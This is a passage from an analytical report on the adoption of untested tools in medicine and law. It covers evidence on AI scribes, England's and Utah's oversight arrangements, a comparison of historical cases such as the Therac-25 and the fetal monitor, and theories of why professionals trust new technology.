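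At Mass General Brigham, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 52.6% to 30.7% after 84 days of using an AI scribe. Rebecca Mishuris, the system's chief health information officer, said that no other intervention in the field had affected burnout to this extent. But clinicians who volunteer to try something new may expect to feel better, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the scribe.

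The Los Angeles trial had a control group, and its results were more modest. Physicians with either scribe improved by nearly three points more than the control group on a scale from 10 to 50 that covers burnout, stress and working conditions. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and burnout was not the trial's main outcome. The researchers want larger trials to confirm the result.

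Scribes probably make doctors' work more bearable, but saving time does not seem to be the main reason. In the trial, DAX users reported about as much relief as Nabla users, although DAX saved them almost no time. Mishuris, who was also the senior author of the five-system study, says the time saved there is unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. Perhaps doctors find it less tiring to talk to a patient without typing, or no longer worry about forgetting something before they write it down. In Canada's national programme, about 80% of clinicians reported a significantly lower mental load.

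Using a scribe may have a drawback. Wachter says typing a note sometimes made him realise he had forgotten to ask a question, and he suspects that reading a draft takes less thought. He calls this the biggest open question about scribes.

### Accuracy before and after the doctor's review

In the Los Angeles trial, physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and there was one mild adverse event. Physicians can only report the errors they notice, so their reports give little indication of how many they missed. The five-system study did not assess the quality of the notes, as ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) points out.

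Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration did compare AI scribes' notes with clinicians' notes. They gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

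The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' in all five cases. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and scribes 20.3. Scribes did especially badly when the recording had background noise or a speaker wore a mask. Contracts with the vendors prevented Reddy's team from saying which products did best, so a hospital can't tell from the study which scribe to avoid.

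The clinicians in this comparison had an advantage over ordinary doctors because they were not seeing patients at the same time and had none waiting. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares scribes' notes with notes that clinicians wrote in their normal work. In 18 pairs, the scribes' notes scored slightly higher, 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. They were better organised and more thorough but slightly less accurate. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the matter, but a scribe may well write a worse note than a careful doctor and a better one than a tired doctor. In one vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes had hallucinations.

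All of these studies judged the scribe's draft, but the version that matters to a patient is the one in the medical record after the doctor has corrected it. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on these corrected notes. Researchers have measured time in thousands of clinicians and burnout in a randomised trial, but have barely tested the accuracy of the finished note. None of these studies tested whether patients do better or worse.

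A pilot at the University of California, Davis, gives some idea of how many errors doctors have to catch in a scribe's drafts. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of the drafts. Taylor (2026) reports in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of those drafts left something out and 11.5% contained a hallucination. About 5% had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as an instruction to start taking aspirin or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the other drafts were similar, the 31 physicians had about 400 such notes to catch in two months.

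The vendor supplied figures for 960 notes, of which the physicians left 15% unedited. They may have read these notes and found nothing to correct, since they had found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts they evaluated. But a hospital can't tell from the vendor's figures whether a doctor read an unedited note before signing it.

Doctors also find it hard to keep reading carefully when most notes are fine. Wachter thinks no human would give full attention to the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. This is the same automation bias that may have affected radiologists using computer-aided detection. Omissions are especially easy to overlook, because the doctor has to remember what is missing and the rest of the note still reads well.

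Some errors do get through. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, August 2026) describes a patient who agreed to the use of a scribe and then found a false statement in a medical letter that she had taken psychedelic mushrooms.

Spence recommended that scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether this is feasible. UCSF has no technical way to ensure that a doctor has read a note before signing it. A required confirmation would remind doctors of their responsibility, but they could click it as quickly as they now sign notes.

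### England: from guidance to deployment "at pace"

Spence held up England as an example of better practice. Canada's rules for medical devices generally don't cover scribes. In April 2025, NHS England, which runs England's National Health Service, told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes registered with the medicines and devices regulator as Class I medical devices. But Class I is the lowest risk class, and makers of such devices generally declare their own compliance.

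In June 2025, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote to warn doctors that scribes that did not meet the guidance were “still being widely used in clinical practice” and put clinical safety and patients' data at risk. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* also quotes David Wrigley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body. He wanted NHS England to arrange checks that the products were safe, secure and suitable for the consulting room.

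In January 2026, NHS England published a register of 19 suppliers. Its announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), urged NHS organisations to take advantage of the register and described the technology as generating transcriptions and summaries “accurately”. The suppliers had certified themselves. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* explains that the organisation does not endorse any of them and carries out only “preliminary completion checks”, which means checking whether the forms are complete. Wrigley had asked for a national check, but each hospital or practice still has to do its own assessment before it buys.

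According to the same guidance, the NHS's three-year planning framework directs organisations to deploy scribes "at pace". The guidance says that templates for risk assessments and advice on evaluation and monitoring will follow during 2026 and 2027, so some hospitals will have installed a scribe before they receive advice on monitoring it. A small general practice may find a scribe no easier to test than a rural American hospital finds a sepsis model.

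NHS England did have evidence of benefit. It sponsored a study, led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. With a scribe, clinicians spent 23.5% more of their time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. These time savings are useful for a service with long waiting lists, but the announcement gives no figures for errors in the notes.

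Adoption has continued on this basis. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi as its sole supplier of scribes in July 2026. In October, HIWM, a regional NHS innovation body, announced a programme to help organisations buy and use the technology. HIWM acknowledges in its description of the programme, *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, that the effects on cost and safety “are still not well understood”.

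### Utah's staged review

Doctors using a scribe are supposed to review every note indefinitely, and usually nobody checks whether they do. Utah has tried a different arrangement for a riskier use of AI. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

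For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a sample every week. Checking is therefore most intensive when the state knows least about the AI, and physicians do not have to stay alert through thousands of correct decisions.

Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if none of the patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 1 in 170. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for stronger drugs.

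A hospital could introduce a scribe in a similar way. A second clinician could compare each doctor's first signed notes with the recordings, then check a small sample every week, including after each software update. At Davis, physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the evaluation form, not counting reading the note. Listening to the recordings would take much longer, but a hospital would need only a few hundred recordings to find out how many serious errors were in the notes its doctors signed.

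## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases include eleven tools and operations, which the table lists separately. For each one, it gives the number of years from first sale or early routine use to the first independent test that could have shown the main claim to be wrong.

| Tool or operation | Who vouched for it | What people knew when use became common | Years to first adequate test | What the test showed | What happened to use |
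|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal monitor | Obstetricians at leading universities | Hospitals' own before-and-after figures | 8 (1968–1976) | More caesareans, no better results for babies; later trials found fewer seizures | Rose to 85% of US births by 2002 |
| CT scanner | Radiologists | Accurate diagnosis, little about patients' health | About 5 for accuracy, decades for survival | Accurate, and life-saving in some uses | Became routine |
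| Pulse oximeter | Harvard's hospitals and the anaesthetists' society | Accurate readings, mostly in people with light skin | 7 (1986–1993) | Staff caught far more low oxygen, but deaths did not fall | Became routine |
| Therac-25 | Its maker | Good record of earlier machines | 3 (1983–1986) | Fast typing could cause a massive overdose | FDA sought a halt to routine use in 1987; maker agreed to add hardware safeguards |
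| TruDi with AI | Its maker, with FDA clearance | Accurate tracking in bench tests | None after 5 years | No result yet | Continues; two lawsuits under way in early 2026 |
| Keyhole gallbladder removal | Surgeons who pioneered it | Quick recovery, some bile duct injuries | 4 (1988–1992) | Little or no advantage over a small open cut | Stayed standard |
| Keyhole hysterectomy for cancer | US and European guidelines | Easier recovery, apparently equal survival | At least 10 (to 2018) | More deaths and recurrences | Surgeons changed practice |
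| Computer-aided detection | FDA, then Congress through Medicare | It marked missed cancers on old films | 9 (1998–2007) | More false alarms, hardly any more cancers found | Over 90% of digital facilities still had it in 2016 |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Epic | The maker's own accuracy figures | 3 (2018–2021) | Missed two-thirds of sepsis cases | Over 100 organisations still used it four years later |
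| AI for legal research | Publishers, and lawyers' own impressions | No independent results | 1 (2023–2024) | Legal tools made errors in 17% to 33% of answers | Kept rising |
| AI scribe | Vendors, then official lists in Ontario and England | Doctors felt less burdened | 2 (2023–2025), for time and burnout | Small savings of time, some relief | Still rising |

In most of these cases, the people who vouched for the tool had checked something easier to measure than the benefit they promised. Mammography software, for instance, could find tumours on old films without helping a radiologist find more of them in a busy clinic.

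Disappointing results seldom ended a tool's use. They changed practice most clearly for the Therac-25 and keyhole hysterectomy, where patients had died. Clinics and hospitals mostly kept using tools that had merely failed to help.

Researchers have tested recent software sooner than they tested the older machines. They could run the sepsis model on records a hospital already had, and test legal tools by typing in questions. But they mainly tested accuracy, which takes less time than finding out whether anyone is better off.

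### Colleagues or sales representatives

The best-known study of how doctors take up something new is *Medical Innovation* (1966), by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel. It followed the adoption of tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953, in four small Illinois cities. Interviewers asked 228 doctors whom they turned to for advice and whom they talked to about their work. The researchers then used prescription records to find out when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Doctors who advised each other or talked about medicine tended to start prescribing it at about the same time. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, quotes the researchers' explanation that people facing an ambiguous decision look to each other and arrive at a shared view.

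The study became a standard example of peer influence, but it left out the drug companies' marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, sent every doctor in the country about two mailings a week in the first year, and its sales representatives visited doctors everywhere. If all the doctors in a town hear the same sales pitch, they may start prescribing a drug around the same time without influencing each other.

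To test this, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three magazines popular with doctors. For each month, they estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would begin. When they left out advertising, a doctor whose contacts had all adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of adopting it as a doctor whose contacts had not. When they included advertising, the peer effect was no longer statistically significant on any of four measures of peer contact, but Lederle's advertising still had a clear effect.

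The reanalysis removes the evidence for peer influence in this study, but it doesn't prove that doctors ignored each other. Lederle's accumulated advertising and the number of doctors using the drug rose together, so a statistical model can't easily separate their effects. The advertising figures were also the same for every doctor in a given month. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that their method could miss a subtle effect, particularly if advertising made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues then persuaded them to try it.

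The doctors' own answers suggest something like that. When asked what had influenced them most, 38% named sales representatives and 20% named colleagues. But colleagues were the most common final source of information before a doctor adopted the drug, at 28%, compared with 5% for sales representatives. Doctors may be wrong about what influences them, though, as Fineberg points out in *Effects of Clinical Evaluation on the Diffusion of Medical Technology*.

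Tetracycline was also an easy choice because it resembled drugs that doctors already used, had fewer side effects, and worked or failed within days. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied a harder choice, a drug for a chronic and sometimes fatal viral infection. Doctors could not quickly see whether the drug was working, and experts disagreed about the best treatment. The researchers had the manufacturer's records of sales calls to individual doctors, so they could account for marketing much more precisely. This time the peer effect remained, and doctors who prescribed the drug heavily had more influence than those who prescribed it occasionally.

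Peer influence is therefore most plausible as an explanation when a tool is risky and its results are slow to appear, as with the fetal monitor and keyhole hysterectomy. But one manufacturer of fetal monitors was paying for research at a leading university, so an obstetrician who followed the experts there may also have been influenced by the manufacturer. Peer influence explains little of the use of mammography software, which few radiologists used until Medicare paid for it, or of the sepsis model, which came with the hospital's records system.

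### Rules, copying and professional norms

Hospitals and law firms also respond to pressures that individual doctors and lawyers may hardly notice. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field so alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads an organisation to copy others when it is unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share the same training and move between employers.

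Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, a New York public television station that relied on government money. When the Reagan administration cut its funding, the station felt pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington.

Most of the medical cases involve at least one of these pressures. The anaesthetists' society made the oximeter a professional norm before the large trial was finished. Medicare's quality measure pushed hospitals to act on sepsis, and England's health service has told its organisations to install scribes "at pace". Copying is a likely reason hospitals rushed to buy CT scanners, since they could easily see that a competitor had one even if they could not measure what a scanner did for their patients.

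Hospitals feel similar pressure over AI. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *New CIO Report* (2026) is a white paper based on a survey and interviews with more than 60 health system technology leaders. Of these leaders, 94% said that delays in putting AI into use would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Only 4% of health systems had expanded AI widely with measurable results, so the leaders' fear of falling behind evidently did not depend on having seen others succeed.

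These pressures also help explain why a tool stays in use after a disappointing test. For example, insurers kept paying for mammography software, and hospitals kept training staff on the fetal monitor.

DiMaggio and Powell's account can be made to fit almost any adoption, which weakens it. Professional norms spread the oximeter, which was worth adopting, and guidelines endorsed keyhole hysterectomy, which turned out to increase deaths. The account also leaves out self-interest. *Medical Innovations* (Blume, 2013) reviews the sociology of medical technology and finds that professional interests and the search for competitive advantage played major roles alongside the pressures to conform. Surgeons' fear of losing gallbladder patients is one example.

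Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, started using ChatGPT on his own, so institutional pressures don't explain his case. They also explain little about the Therac-25, because so few hospitals had one.

### Do users trust a tool more than its builders do?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a different reason why people trust untested technology. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance systems, he found that the people most certain of the missiles' accuracy were often not the ones who had produced the figures. He called this pattern the certainty trough and returned to it in a chapter titled "The Certainty Trough" (1998).

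He described three groups. Engineers and scientists who work directly on a technology know the assumptions and awkward results behind the official figures, so they are fairly uncertain about it. Managers and users who are committed to the technology but had no part in producing the evidence see only the finished figures and feel much surer. Opponents and people who favour a competing technology are the least certain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed managers and users are at the low point, or trough.

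*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Marai's group at the University of Illinois Chicago, which works with cancer specialists on software that predicts how patients will fare. In 2025 the group noticed clinicians trusting the predictions of a "digital twin", a computer model of a patient, without reservation, although its builders knew that some of those predictions were wrong. The builders had included a gallery of similar patients so that users could see how the software reached its predictions. The people who helped to build the tool liked this feature, but other users ignored it.

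Marai and colleagues don't say how many clinicians or wrong predictions were involved, so their account is an anecdote, though they had no obvious reason to invent a flaw in a tool they built. They also admit that, despite knowing exactly where their own tool failed, they have used another team's program to outline cells in images since 2024 without checking how anyone had validated it. They trusted it because it did what they needed reasonably well.

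The older cases fit the certainty trough less well. According to their critics, the inventors of the fetal monitor predicted that it would halve cerebral palsy, which suggests they were more confident than most users. AECL's engineers told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, but a hospital physicist found out how to produce one. Some of AECL's programmers may have had private doubts, but there is no known record of them. Builders who also sell a product have a reason to sound certain, and a builder who works on one part may know little about the rest.

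A hospital can still apply MacKenzie's idea by asking to speak to the people who tested a product instead of those who sell it. Developers may be more willing than a sales team to say which patients their software works poorly for.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Once a tool is in daily use, professionals may stop questioning its output. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and deliberately made 12 of them wrong.

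With a correct suggestion from the supposed AI, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. With a wrong one, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

The radiologists knew that no patient would be harmed, so they might have been more careful with real patients. But the experiment could also understate the problem. Almost a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than most clinics would tolerate, and people probably become less watchful when errors are rare.

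This kind of automation bias probably contributed to the results of mammography software, and it is the main worry when a doctor signs an AI scribe's fiftieth note of the week. It may also explain why lawyers who knew about hallucinations still let them through. It can't explain why anyone bought these tools, because the bias begins only when someone is using one. It also has little to do with keyhole surgery, where the surgeon works from a camera image without automated advice.

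The Therac-25 operators had almost the opposite problem. They had learned to dismiss the machine's frequent error messages, as nurses may do with sepsis alerts. A hospital that trains its staff only to be more sceptical of a machine could make this worse, because they might also dismiss the occasional true alarm.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Nobody can check everything, yet all these accounts treat deference as a weakness. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. If a patient has good reason to think that her doctor has good reason to believe a drug works, then she has good reason to believe it too. If she insisted on judging the evidence herself, she would probably reach a worse conclusion.

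Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all its evidence alone. A radiologist cannot check all of the physics of a scanner, the software that builds its images and the statistics in every trial. Hardwig's point is that requiring her to do so would force her to give up most of what she now knows.

This defence applies to many of the people in these cases. For instance, the Therac-25's operators could not have checked its software. Peter LoDuca understandably trusted Schwartz, a longtime colleague, though court rules made him responsible for the brief he signed.

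But Hardwig's argument holds only if someone actually has the evidence. Ontario's doctors relied on the province, which had often relied on the vendors' word, and FDA clearance can similarly rest on a chain of untested devices. The doctor at the end of such a chain may be acting sensibly even though the agency or company in the middle is not.

Some people think hospitals have to rely on others. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2024 that he did not believe a single US health system was “capable of validating an AI algorithm” in clinical care (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025). His main concern was whether health systems could tell if AI improved patients' health. Michigan and Mass General Brigham have both tested the accuracy of a sepsis model, but they are large academic systems with researchers on staff, so Califf's remark is closer to the truth for small hospitals.

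A hospital that cannot test a technology itself can still ask, in a few emails, who has tested it, on which patients, and what they measured. In several cases in the table, an honest answer would have been that nobody had yet tested the claim that mattered. Schwartz has a weaker defence than the hospitals, because he could easily have checked for himself.

### How often established practices fail a test

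Eight cases chosen for a report can't show how often professions adopt something that does not work. The most cited attempt to count is *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), in which Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed the original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. They found 363 papers that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed it, meaning that the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) upheld it, and 79 were inconclusive.

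Among the papers with a clear result, an established practice was about as likely to fail as to pass. That failure rate can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because the practices researchers test are more doubtful than most. Researchers seldom spend years testing a practice that nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg. Editors at leading journals also prefer results that will surprise readers or change what they do, and a reversal does both.

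Some selection works the other way. Supporters of a procedure may prevent a trial by calling it unethical, as McKinlay described, and a practice that never undergoes a trial can't be reversed. Many practices are also too minor or too rare to attract funding for a trial. Nobody knows how these influences balance out, so although the 40% shows that plenty of practices had become established without good evidence, it can't be applied to a particular untested tool.

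The cases in the table are an even more selective sample. The Therac-25 is well documented because patients died and their families sued. A physicist who finds a fault on the day a machine arrives will usually return the machine without writing a paper, and a tool that works as promised is seldom investigated. The table includes CT scanners and oximeters partly to correct for this, but deliberately adding successes does not make the sample representative. The proportion of successes in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how often early adopters are right.

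### Tools that health systems refused or dropped

Some health systems check AI tools rather than merely buying them. In a commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (2026), the researcher Hossein Estiri lists questions for identifying them. They include whether a hospital can test a vendor's claims on its own patients, and whether it decided in advance what would make it switch a tool off. He thinks the most revealing question is whether the hospital has ever turned down a system that worked technically but lacked clinical evidence.

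It is useful to ask whether a hospital has ever rejected a product, though one refusal proves little about how carefully it checks them. The hospital might reject a weak product and then accept the next without checking it. A cautious hospital may also have no refusals because it considers very few products and has had nothing to reject.

Several health systems have given up AI tools for different reasons. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* reports that Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual navigator meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it recommended urgent or emergency care when something more suitable was available. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before it went live because installing it was far more complicated than the vendor had said. City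 of Hope, a cancer centre in California, stopped using a commercial documentation tool over security and privacy concerns and built its own.

The retreat continued in 2026. In October, *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026) covered uses of AI that leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere were still refusing. In November, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reported that technology leaders were dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant, including AI fall cameras at the health system Renown. Many chief medical and nursing officers at major health systems also think their own employers' spending on AI is outrunning strategic discipline, according to *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold* (Dyrda, 2026).

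Dropping a tool isn't always a sign of better checking. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) says that Epic's own AI features now let hospitals avoid adding another vendor. MUSC Health in South Carolina had planned to use a smaller company's tool for handling denied insurance claims, but chose Epic's at the last moment because it came out sooner. A hospital that replaces a small vendor's untested product with an untested one from Epic still has no evidence that the tool works. The switch may save money and leave fewer contracts to manage, which are sensible aims but separate from testing.

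Other health systems have changed how they choose AI tools. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, the chief innovation officer of Boston Children's Hospital admits that urgency “sometimes outpaced our diligence” in its early deals with AI companies. The hospital now compares competing products before it signs a large contract. Reid Health in Indiana decides what problem it wants to solve before looking at AI, and tracks the results after installation. Mass General Brigham stopped pilots without proper oversight. It monitors how a tool performs in real use before extending it to the whole system, according to MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*.

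The chief digital officer of Baptist Health in Jacksonville, a different organisation from the one in South Florida, told Becker's Hospital Review that it had made the opposite mistake and been too cautious where it already had clear uses for AI. Such caution can be a serious error, as the history of steroids before premature birth shows. But his remedy was to require a measurable return from each project, in clinicians' time or in money, and a tool could meet that requirement without anyone checking its effect on patients.

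These executives' accounts of their own decisions, given to trade publications, show that hospitals have some freedom to refuse a tool despite competitive pressure, but they can't show how common refusal is. Refusing is easiest before the tool becomes part of how a hospital trains its staff and earns its income.

### Why some errors lasted longer than others

The explanations above help to show why people adopt untested tools, but how much harm follows depends more on the tool and on who uses it. Lawyers filed invented citations even though citations are easy to check, but that ease helped to expose the errors quickly because opposing lawyers had a reason to look. Avianca's lawyers found the fake cases within weeks, whereas surgeons needed a ten-year trial to learn that keyhole hysterectomy was causing deaths. A tool that is easy to check is therefore safer mainly when someone other than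 its user has a reason to check it.

Errors also last longer when the harm is hard to see or even looks like success. When a healthy baby is born after a false alarm, the parents may believe that the fetal monitor saved it, and nobody can point to a particular cancer that a CT scan caused. A doctor's long experience with a tool is poor evidence about such harms, and only a comparison between groups of patients can reveal them. The Therac-25 burned its patients at once, but the maker still denied the cause for months, and hospitals that each knew of only one injury had trouble seeing a pattern.

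It also matters who bears the harm. Doctors get relief from an AI scribe, but patients bear the risk of a wrong note. Clinics earned a fee for mammography software while women without cancer went through the extra biopsies, and the oximeter's errors fell mainly on patients with dark skin. In such cases the adopter may be satisfied with a tool that is harming someone else. Lawyers bear more of the harm themselves, through fines and embarrassment, but many still failed to check, so penalizing users does not fully solve the problem.

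Finally, a test result is useful only while the product stays much the same. The result of the cervical cancer trial is still a good guide because an open hysterectomy in 2026 is similar enough to the operation that surgeons tested. Software, however, can change within months. Epic has already released a successor to the sepsis model that Michigan tested in 2021, and the mammography program in the Swedish trial also has a newer version.

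Software can also get worse when nobody changes it. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm to predict which cancer patients are likely to die and remind their doctors to ask what care they want at the end of life. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. A test before installation could not have caught the decline. Staff found it in a routine check, long after the algorithm had become part of the doctors' work.
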